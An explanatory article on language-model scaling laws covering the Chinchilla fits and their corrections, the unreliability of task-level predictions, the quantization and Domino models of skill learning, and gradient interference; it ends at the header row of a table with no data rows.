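# How a language model's parts and training data determine which abilities improve or worsen with size

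## What scaling laws measure and what they leave out

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates a model's average prediction error to the resources used to train it. Developers fit such formulas to training runs of small models, then use them to estimate how a larger model will perform. The formulas predict average error fairly well, but they are much less useful for predicting what the larger model will be able to do. Some tasks improve early, some improve only at large sizes, and some get worse, and the formula doesn't show which tasks will follow which pattern. The research described here tries to explain those differences by studying the model's internal parts and the text it was trained on.

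A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that did come next. This penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. Loss is the average penalty over many tokens, so lower is better. At a loss of 2, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about 13.5%. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training changes them in small steps that reduce the loss.

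### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

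The layers contain attention heads and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. An attention head moves information between positions. For the current token, it computes a weight for each position up to and including the current one, then brings in a weighted mixture of their information. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of intermediate units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Width is the number of entries in the running vector, and depth is the number of layers.

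*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two DeepMind models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion. Both have 80 layers. Gopher has a width of 16,384 and 128 attention heads per layer, and Chinchilla has half of each. In both models, the feed-forward layer expands to four times the width. With width w, the attention heads in one layer need about 4w² parameters and the feed-forward layer needs about 8w², so roughly two thirds of the parameters are in feed-forward layers. Chinchilla has about a quarter of Gopher's parameters because it has half the width at the same depth, whereas halving only the depth would have left about half.

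A component here is any identifiable part of a trained network, whether a layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction in the running vector that has acquired a meaning. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Researchers usually test what a component does by ablation, which means disabling it, for example by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and checking which predictions get worse. The trained model was using the component for any predictions that get worse. The result is harder to interpret if none do, because another component may do the same work.

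### The aggregate law and compute-optimal training

The aggregate scaling law predicts loss from two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^a + B/D^b

The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the measured losses of many training runs. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because even an ideal predictor could not fully predict text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain however long the model trained. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, in a finite number of steps. The formula adds these terms because Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into three parts and assumed that the second depends only on N and the third only on D. In an earlier law, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the effect of more data depends on the model's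 size.

Both correctable terms shrink slowly. When the exponent a is about 0.35, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by about 21%, and halving that term takes about seven times as many parameters.

Training has a price in arithmetic operations, roughly C = 6ND. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections costs about twice as much again. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the approximation against a full count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found it within about 10%. A fixed budget C can therefore buy a large model and little data, or a small model and a lot. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. To find it, substitute D = C/(6N) into the law and set the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

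a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

At this point 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best amount of data as C^(a/(a+b)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes in its derivation that the fitted values of a and b are nearly equal, so both quantities grow roughly with the square root of the compute budget and the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes.

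Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any new compute into model size: with ten times the compute, 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the training tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier study's learning-rate schedule, which was the same for all runs and made short runs perform worse than they could have. They then trained Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher, with about the same compute but on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

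The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published figure and refitted the law. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed constants less accurate. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla with 20. The refit agrees with the ratio of 20 and gives L0 = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

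The corrected formula gives the following predictions for the two models. The last row is the exact optimum for Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations. Gopher's budget, by the same 6ND rule, was about 14% smaller.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
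| Optimum | 73 billion | 1.34 trillion | 0.0803 | 0.0764 | 1.9739 |

Gopher has a smaller size term than Chinchilla but a larger data term, which gives it a higher predicted loss. Chinchilla is so close to the optimum of about 18 tokens per parameter that its predicted loss matches the optimal loss to four decimal places. Only 0.157 of Chinchilla's predicted loss, about 8%, lies above the floor L0. If the estimate of the floor is right, everything such a model could still learn from more size and data must come from reducing that 8%.

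*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the "compute-optimal" ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who will run a model many times prefer a smaller one trained on far more tokens per parameter. Llama 2 7B, for instance, was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter.

The formula's rule that model size and data grow together has held up, but its forecasts of loss beyond the runs it was fitted to are less reliable. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the Chinchilla data again and put the exponent for model size at about 0.50, though with an uncertainty more than forty times the published one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the same formula fits the known runs well but predicts held-out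 larger runs less and less accurately as the gap in compute widens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the optimiser had not reached the best possible fit. But in a synthetic case, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75 at 300 times the compute of the largest run.

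Most of this literature is also based on small models. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 13 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

### What the average hides

Even if the formula were exact, it would describe only the average loss over all tokens, in which each kind of text counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000. If the loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0.5, the model would have gone from hopeless to competent at that skill, but the average loss would drop by only 0.00045. The predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is more than fifty times as large. A skill could also get worse with just as little effect on the average.

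Test scores add a second distortion. A model gets a multiple-choice question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than every wrong one. The correct answer's probability can therefore rise for a long time without changing the score on that question, until a small further rise takes the score from zero to full marks.

The Chinchilla results show that a lower average loss need not mean a better score in every subject. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the average score rose from 60.0% for Gopher to 67.6% for Chinchilla. Conceptual physics rose from 49.4% to 67.2% and international law from 77.7% to 90.9%, but college mathematics fell from 37% to 32% and econometrics from 43.0% to 38.6%. Chinchilla did better on 51 subjects, the same on two and worse on four. Some of the drops may be due to chance, since five answers in a hundred is a small difference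 on a short test. Chinchilla is also smaller than Gopher and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, measured the contrast. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text: C4, which is filtered English web pages, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. To the law that predicts loss, they added a second, in which the error rate on tests falls exponentially as the loss falls. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, the two laws together predicted the average error over 17 tests to within 0.05%, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train the model. On HellaSwag alone, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the prediction was off by 26%. For the model trained on C4,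 the HellaSwag prediction was off by 80%, although the average was again almost exactly right. Averages can be more accurate than the individual predictions because errors in opposite directions cancel. The RedPajama average also depended heavily on one run. Without the only 1.4-billion-parameter model used for fitting, its prediction error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed the same data task by task. Gadre and colleagues had evaluated 46 tasks but averaged only the 17 on which at least one model of 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. This filter is a sensible way to get a clear signal, and Gadre and colleagues report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate their result. But it leaves out many of the tasks whose progress is hardest to predict. Lourie and colleagues plotted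 scores on all 46 tasks against loss and found that, after an exponential transformation of the loss, the scores followed a straight line on only 18 of them (39%).

The other 28 tasks failed in several ways. On some, the score fell as loss improved, which is inverse scaling, and on others it changed direction. Some improved but with so much scatter that a line fit them poorly, and some showed no trend at all. The rest showed what the paper calls breakthrough scaling, a flat stretch followed by a steep rise. This may be the hardest case to forecast, because the flat stretch gives no sign of where the rise will begin.

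The study also found that the choice of validation text, the held-out text on which one measures loss, can reverse a conclusion. Researchers need a common validation text to compare models trained on different collections, since the training losses come from different material. When loss is measured on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama score the same on HellaSwag at equal loss. When it is measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models score clearly higher at equal loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models look better when loss is measured on C4, and the C4 models look better when it is measured on code. The models and their test scores are the same in both comparisons, and only the loss measurements differ. A likely reason for the reversal is that RedPajama contains a good deal of code and C4 very little. A C4 model that matches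 a RedPajama model's loss on code is then probably the stronger model of English, so it scores higher on English tests.

The 39% is good evidence that nobody can assume a smooth curve for a given task without checking, but it is a poor estimate of how many abilities are predictable in principle. It describes models of at most 6.9 billion parameters on one set of tests, and a task without a trend at that size may show one in larger models. Some of the irregularity also comes from the testing rather than the models. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks with a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and scaled cleanly in the other, but the two versions had different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ had no trend in the second study because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues left one of the ten tasks out of their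 analysis because the software that ran it had wrong answer labels.

### Explaining scaling from components and data

The formula predicts the same loss for any two models with the same N and D, regardless of their shape or training text. Researchers can refit the constants for different text, but the new constants do not show which tasks the change helped. Researchers in the rest of this literature propose to study what the formula omits: for a given task, how often the training text exercises it, which components carry it out, and what happens to those components when the model is wider, deeper or trained on different data. The smooth overall curve might be the sum of many separate changes that occur at different times.

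The research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes three families of explanation for why loss follows a power law. One derives it from the geometry of the data, and another from the mathematics of a simplified kind of learning called kernel regression. The third supposes that language contains a long tail of ever rarer pieces that a model must learn separately. The quantization model develops this idea, calling its units of skill quanta. This third explanation bears most directly on single tasks because it gives an order in which the pieces are learned. The agenda also includes the objection that all three explanations treat the data as flat, as if its pieces were independent, when a real model learns some things early that make later things learnable.

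Four of the agenda's questions recur throughout the subject. The first is which properties of a task, and of its relation to the training text, make its scaling predictable. The second is what causes abrupt gains. The third is how to tell, when larger models do worse on a task, whether still larger ones will recover, and at what size. The fourth concerns representations, the patterns in the running vector that stand for features of the text. It asks whether, as size grows, they become more alike across models, whether they become simpler in structure, and whether they move towards or away from human concepts. The answer to the fourth question affects the other three, because researchers can study the internals of a small model far more easily than those of a large one, and the results carry over only if the large model is organised in a similar way.

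Predictable average gains make it easy to justify training a larger model, but its specific abilities, including dangerous ones, remain hard to predict. A developer who knew which data and components an ability depends on could test and prepare for it before building a model that has it.

### Correlation, cause and prediction

Explanations of this kind vary in strength, and papers do not always make clear how strong an explanation they have shown. Suppose researchers find a certain attention head in every model in a family above one billion parameters and in none below. Only the models with the head solve a particular puzzle.

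So far, the head only correlates with the gain. Such a correlation is easy to find and can easily mislead, because nearly everything in a model changes with size. Any two things that first appear between 500 million and one billion parameters will correlate perfectly across the family.

Showing that the head causes the gain requires an intervention. The usual one is ablation, which means disabling the head in a large model and checking whether the puzzle score falls back while scores on unrelated tasks stay the same. If so, the finished model relies on the head, but this does not quite show that acquiring the head separated the large models from the small ones, since the small ones may lack other things too. Stronger evidence would come from changing the training so that a large model never forms the head, or so that a small one does.

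Testing whether the head predicts the gain requires a model that played no part in finding the pattern. Researchers measure the head in that model, write down the puzzle score they expect, and only then run the test. The forecast should also be more accurate than one based on the model's size or loss alone; otherwise, measuring the head has added nothing. A component can pass this test without causing the gain, just as a barometer forecasts rain without causing it. Even a component that caused the gain in every earlier model can predict badly if the next model solves the puzzle another way. Anwar and colleagues raise a related worry that progress measures, which are internal quantities that rise smoothly before an ability appears, can be perfectly predictable themselves and still fail to track the ability.

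## Splitting the loss into skills learned one at a time

The quantization model describes a network's knowledge as a long list of separate pieces, each of which the network either has or lacks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed it to explain how average loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. The pieces, or quanta, take their name from Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a single fact, or a rule such as how to continue a numbered list. (In machine learning, "quantization" more often means storing parameters at lower numerical precision, which is unrelated.)

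The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Prediction problems such as language break down into discrete quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn them in order of usefulness. A larger network therefore knows everything a smaller one knows, plus some items further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law. A few help constantly, and a very long tail of others helps only rarely.

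Under the second hypothesis, extra size only adds quanta, so no task should get worse as models grow. Inverse scaling therefore needs another explanation.

### From skill frequencies to a power law

Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used. The third hypothesis gives the share of tokens that need quantum k as

p(k) = k^(−(a+1)) / Z

where a is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that every token needs exactly one quantum, and that the average loss on a quantum's tokens falls from H to L0 when the network learns it. A network with the first n quanta then has a loss of L0 on the tokens they cover and H on the rest, so its average loss is

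L = L0 + (H − L0) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + ...]

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that need a quantum the network lacks. Approximating the sum with an integral gives n^(−a)/(aZ), so the excess loss (the loss above L0) is proportional to n^(−a).

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters therefore has room for N/c quanta, and its excess loss is proportional to N^(−a). They also assume that a network must see at least m examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p(k) examples of quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn is quantum n, where D × p(n) = m. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(a+1)) and the excess loss proportional to D^(−a/(a+1)). The data exponent is smaller than the size exponent because each further quantum is rarer than the one before, so learning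 it requires a larger increase in data but the same increase in parameters. Training steps have the same exponent as data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The size exponent a was 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models that the team used to test the theory. At that value, doubling the parameters multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.083) = 0.944, a cut of about 5.6%. Doubling the data cuts it by about 5.2%. Halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters. The loss falls this slowly because the tail of rare quanta is so long. The most common quantum would help with about 8% of tokens and the thousandth with one in 22,000, yet a network that had learned the first thousand would still have 54% of the excess loss it started with. The formula also predicts that a skill used a tenth as often in text as another needs ten times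 the data and about 8.4 times the parameters to be learned.

The exponent of 0.083 is much lower than the 0.35 in the Chinchilla law, largely because it describes the fall in the whole mean loss, without first subtracting the floor L0. Using it here amounts to setting L0 to zero, which is very unlikely to be right for language. The 5.6% is therefore better read as an illustration of the formula than as a measurement of how much doubling a model's size lowers its loss.

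### A toy task with known skills

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset, multitask sparse parity, from quanta they chose themselves. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. The answer is the parity of three particular bits among the remaining 100, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. Each subtask uses a different three, which the network has to identify from examples. Parity suits this test because a network that has found only two of the three bits still does no better than chance. The researchers set a to 0.4, so that the frequency of subtask k was proportional to k^(−1.4), and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

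On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. It dropped on the most common subtasks first, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly. Wider networks and larger training sets solved more subtasks. The results for width were noisier than those for data, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns.

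The exponents agreed less well with the theory. For a = 0.4, the predicted exponent for the fall in loss with training steps was 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. The networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected, with the time needed proportional to a subtask's frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. When the team repeated the experiment with other values of a, the size exponent was below a when a was small and above a when a was large. They suspect that a network's width affects both its capacity and how well it trains.

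A later paper derived the sudden drops from the mathematics of training. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied a simplified network in which the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, one for each layer. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so progress is very slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow. The fraction of a skill that the network has learned by time T is

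r(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/r0 − 1) × e^(−gpT))

where r0 is the fraction at the start, p is the skill's frequency and g is a constant that includes the learning rate. The result is an S-shaped curve. Its midpoint comes at a time proportional to 1/p, as the quantization model assumes, and the exponents for size, data and time are also the same. Nam and colleagues adjusted the formula to a real two-layer network by fitting one constant on a single skill, and it then predicted when the later skills would emerge in a network that had to learn five. Their equations have the skills built in, however, and don't let one skill affect another. They show how discrete skills would produce a power law, and leave open whether language is made of such skills.

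### Skills that wait their turn

The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into parameter changes, may explain why rare subtasks were learned early. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The 1/p rule predicts that the rare task would take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network started to make rapid progress on it just as it finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

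Their explanation starts from the gradient, which lists how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its entry, so a task that appears a tenth as often contributes a tenth as much to the change. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the changes according to the recent size of the gradient. SignGD, an extreme relative of Adam, moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only for the direction. While the common task still has a large gradient, it determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient shrinks to almost nothing, and the rare task determines the directions of steps that are still full size. In simulations with SignGD, the rare task never took more than about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was.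 With plain gradient descent the delay grew as 1/p, and Adam fell in between. This competition only delays a rare skill, unlike gradient interference, in which updates from other tasks undo what the network has learned about it.

The Domino model takes the effect to its limit. The network learns skills strictly one after another, and each takes the same time.

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
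|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | All at once, each at a pace set by its frequency | One after another |
| Time until skill n is learned | Proportional to n^(a+1) | Proportional to n |
| Exponent for model size | a | a |
| Exponent for training steps | a/(a+1) | a |
| Step exponent if a = 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Step exponent if a = 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues measured on the toy task is closer to the Domino value. The corrected Chinchilla fit is also closer to it, with exponents of 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data. (When a model sees each text only once, data and training steps are equivalent.) The original Chinchilla constants, about 0.34 and 0.28, were closer to the quantization model's prediction, so the correction by Besiroglu and colleagues removed some of the evidence for that model.

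Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes real training. When they reran the 500-subtask experiment with several settings of Adam, the best settings gave exponents mostly between the two predictions. Learning skills strictly one at a time also requires each skill to be far more common than the next. In the tail of a power law, the thousandth skill is only about 0.1% more common than the one after it, so many skills there would have to progress together.

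They also tested the idea on a language model. If common skills crowd out rare ones, giving more weight to tokens with high loss should speed up training. This worked for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design with about 120 million parameters, when they applied the extra weight for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Applying it for longer reduced the benefit or even slowed training, perhaps because many high-loss tokens are noise that no model can learn to predict.

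### Losses on single tokens in Pythia

Real text isn't labeled with the skill each token requires, so Michaud and colleagues looked for traces of discrete skills in the losses on individual tokens. They used several of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which suit this because they were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, and differ mainly in size. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings, and were tested on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The team calculated the exponent of 0.083 from the six smaller models and left out the largest, whose mean loss did not fit the trend.

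Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on a greater share of tokens. This fits the idea that models improve with size by solving more cases outright. But the solved tokens contribute almost nothing to the mean loss, most of which comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model gives the correct token a probability between 3% and 0.1%.

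The distribution of Pythia losses also lacks the two peaks that the simple version of the theory predicts. If each token needed a single quantum, its loss would be near H before the model learned that quantum and near L0 afterwards, as in the toy task. The loss curves for individual tokens disagree with this version of the theory too, because although the loss on some tokens drops at one particular model size, on most it improves at several sizes.

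Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual curves by analogy with genetics, where a monogenic trait depends on one gene and a polygenic trait depends on many. Similarly, a token whose loss drops once would depend on one quantum, and a token whose loss improves repeatedly would depend on several, which the models acquire at different sizes. Performance on a whole task would stay flat and then rise steeply if the task depends on one quantum, or on several that are close together in the order of learning. It would improve steadily if the task's quanta are spread throughout that order.

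Enough small steps can add up to almost any falling curve. Unless we can predict how many quanta a token needs, the per-token curves cannot refute the hypothesis, and they support it only weakly. The sharp curves are also doubtful, because the comparison used one training run per size, and some of the millions of tokens will show a sharp drop by chance. Repeated runs with different random starting values would show whether the drop always comes at the same size. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation.

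The theory also treats model size and data as separate limits on how many quanta a model can learn. The lower limit determines the loss, so raising the other doesn't help. In practice, however, larger models learn more from the same text.

### Finding candidate skills from gradients

If quanta exist in language models, it should be possible to list some of them. Michaud and colleagues tried to do so by grouping tokens with similar gradients, which are a rough sign that the model uses the same mechanism to predict those tokens. If two tokens share a mechanism, the parameters in it will have similar entries in both gradients, and the entries for most other parameters will be close to zero.

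The method computes the gradient for each token, measures the angle between every pair of gradients, and passes the table of similarities to a standard clustering algorithm. This takes a lot of compute, so the team applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, and to 10,000 tokens. They chose tokens that the model predicted with a probability above about 90%, because when the model predicts a token badly, it may have no mechanism for the method to find. They also left out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the same text.

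Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters made sense. One contained numbers that continue a sequence. Most consisted of a single repeated token, but the examples usually shared a reason for predicting it. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, the clusters included "time" after "Once upon a" and the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day". The clusters could plausibly represent skills, but they only group examples and don't identify which parts of the model produce the predictions.

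If the size exponent a is 0.083, the frequency of quanta plotted against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1.08. The team measured a slope of −1.24 from the cluster sizes and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they counted this as rough agreement. The evidence is weak, because the margin also includes −1.35, the slope expected if the exponent is 0.35, as in the Chinchilla law. The team also tried the method on the toy task, where they had set the slope at −1.4, and got about −1.1. If the method flattens slopes in the same way on text, the true slope for Pythia is steeper than −1.24 and further from the predicted −1.08.

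### Skills that depend on other skills

The original model treats quanta as independent, so frequency alone determines the order in which they are learned. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed that this assumption can fail badly. They extended the toy task with a composite subtask, which requires computing the parity of all 16 bits used by four simple subtasks. When the training data also included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one. None of 40 learned it when trained on it alone, even after two billion examples. Its difficulty depended on what else the network had learned, as in the implicit curriculum, where learning simpler tasks helps a model learn composite ones.

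Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, published in September 2026, build this dependence into the theory. They start from the size of a training step. Let p be the share of examples that need a quantum the network has not yet learned, which they call its demand. Let s be the average progress towards that quantum that the gradient on one such example provides. With learning rate η, each step makes progress of about η × p × s. If the network has a distance d to cover before the quantum works reliably, the time needed is

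T = d / (η × p × s)

The ratio d/s is the quantum's conditional complexity, which is how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, computing the eighth power of a number may be much easier to learn if the network first learns squaring and then applies it three times. A quantum's priority is its demand divided by its conditional complexity, and the network should next learn the available quantum with the highest priority. If all quanta were equally hard to learn, this rule would reduce to the 1/p rule of the original model.

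Their first tests used a hierarchical version of sparse parity, in which the functions form trees. A function at the root returns the parity of two bits, and every function further down returns the NAND of its parent's output and a parity of its own. NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. In a flat control with 64 unrelated functions, the model learned more frequent functions earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Repeated runs gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.77.

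A test with two-part tasks is relevant to the gradual curves in Pythia. For a NAND of two balanced inputs, the lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits if the network knows neither input, 0.5 if it knows one and zero if it knows both. In the example Minniti and colleagues show, a network learned the first input by about step 750. Its loss stayed close to 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps, then fell to nearly zero once it had learned the second input. Theory gives these loss levels in advance, but nobody can yet calculate such levels for tokens of ordinary text.

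Training data could also reverse the order of learning. When questions about a lower function were 1.1 times as common as questions about its parent, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 cases. When they were five times as common, the networks learned the lower function first in 73 of 96 cases, even though the functions were the same in both experiments. With enough examples, the networks apparently learned the lower function directly instead of building it from its parent.

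Conditional complexity added little to frequency as a predictor of learning time. In a hierarchy of 60 functions, frequency explained 91% of the variation in learning time. Adding depth in the tree, as a stand-in for complexity, raised this to 93%, and each level added about 14% to the time. Tests of the scaling exponents gave mixed results. When the size exponent was set in turn to 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, fits across networks with layers 8 to 512 neurons wide gave 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. The data exponents depended heavily on which stretch of training the researchers fitted. In one run the theory predicted 0.25, but the earlier half of the stretch gave 0.43 and the later half 0.12.

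The second task was number naming, turning digits such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". Minniti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with about 29,000 parameters on 300 numbers of up to six digits. At intervals during training, they estimated how much each update helped each predicted word, then looked for groups of words that benefited at the same times. This gave 13 candidate quanta, from which they built a smaller model meant to reproduce the transformer's behaviour. The smaller model chose the same next word as the transformer in 85% of cases, but it named 46% of unseen numbers entirely correctly, compared with 70% for the transformer, so the 13 quanta leave out much of what the transformer does.

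To test the order of learning, the researchers estimated each skill's complexity from how widely an update was spread over the feed-forward layers. A skill's priority is its demand divided by its complexity, and skills with higher priority should be learned earlier. Priority did correlate negatively with learning time, at −0.74 to −0.78 depending on how finely the skills were divided. But complexity alone correlated at 0.68 to 0.87, and more strongly than priority at two of the three levels of division. The result is poor evidence that demand and complexity together predict learning time better than complexity alone. The complexity measure also came from the same training run whose order it was meant to explain, whereas a forecast would have to estimate complexity before the model learns the skill. Nobody has tested the rule on natural language.

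In a separate experiment, Minniti and colleagues wrote a number-naming program with 20 subroutines and used a model built from it to guide the layers of an ordinary transformer during training. The transformer's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7%. A good breakdown of a task can evidently help a network learn it, whether or not networks find that breakdown on their own.

### Whether each skill has its own part of the network

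In the Domino model, skills delay one another because they use the same parameters. If each skill had its own parameters, the network could learn them all at once, and Liu and colleagues calculate that the total learning time would grow with the square root of the number of skills instead of in proportion to it. Separate skills would also be much easier to study, since a researcher could disable one without affecting the rest.

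The 2025 experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks are not divided this way by default. The researchers trained small networks on two unrelated tasks, each combining three subtasks, and then tried to keep the skill for one task and remove the other. They ranked neurons by how much ablating each one changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep, removed the least important, and briefly retrained the network on that task. Even after they removed as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could often still recover some of the unwanted one. The overlap varied with the random starting point, and in some networks the two skills were separate enough for the removal to work. The skills separated much more cleanly when further training on the wanted task included a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, so the mixing came from ordinary training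 and the tasks themselves did not require it.

They also tried to cut Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, down to a smaller model specialized in Python code. One version removed the components with the lowest estimated importance for Python, and another removed components at random. After a moderate amount of retraining on Python, both performed equally well. If the model had kept its knowledge of Python in a distinct set of neurons, the first version should have performed better.

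This result is suggestive, but it doesn't settle the question for single skills. Python is a broad domain that draws on many abilities, including some general knowledge of English. The importance scores were estimates that agreed only moderately with the effect of ablating each component. Retraining may also repair most kinds of damage, whatever the researchers remove, and a better method might find a separation that this one missed.

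Minniti and colleagues point out that quanta can share parameters and still be discrete skills, as long as their effects on the output remain distinguishable. But overlap undermines the quantization model's prediction of how loss changes with model size, which assumes that each quantum occupies a fixed number of parameters. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 skills as random, overlapping directions in a parameter space with fewer dimensions than skills. With frequencies proportional to 1/k, the quantization model predicts a size exponent of zero, but the simulation gave about 0.34. This is close to the Chinchilla value, though that may be a coincidence. The size exponent in the simulation depended on how the skills shared parameters as well as on how often each one occurred.

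## Why rare tasks need larger models

When skills share parameters, training on one can damage another. The model soon recovers a common skill because the next batch of text contains more examples of it, but hundreds of steps may pass before the next example of a rare skill. By then, updates for other skills may have undone what the model learned. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, May 2026) argues that this gradient interference helps explain why large models learn tasks that small ones miss. The paper combines an argument from scaling laws, a small network that can be analysed exactly, and language models of up to 4 billion parameters.

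### Loss that more data cannot remove

In the aggregate law, a model's excess loss is the sum of a size term, A/N^a, and a data term, B/D^b. Training a small model on enough text could nearly eliminate the data term, but no amount of text would reduce the size term.

Now compare a small model that has unlimited data with a large one that has only a compute-optimal amount. At the compute-optimal point, the data term is a/b times the size term, so a large model with N parameters has an excess loss of (1 + a/b) × A/N^a. A small model with n parameters and unlimited data has an excess loss of A/n^a. The large model wins if

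N/n > (1 + a/b)^(1/a)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 exponents, the large model has to be about 10 times the size of the small one. With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, the ratio is about 7, and it stays between 6 and 8 if each exponent is moved up or down by its standard error of 0.02.

The corrected formula gives these figures for smaller models that try to match Chinchilla, whose excess loss was 0.157:

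| Parameters | Excess loss with unlimited data | Tokens needed to match Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
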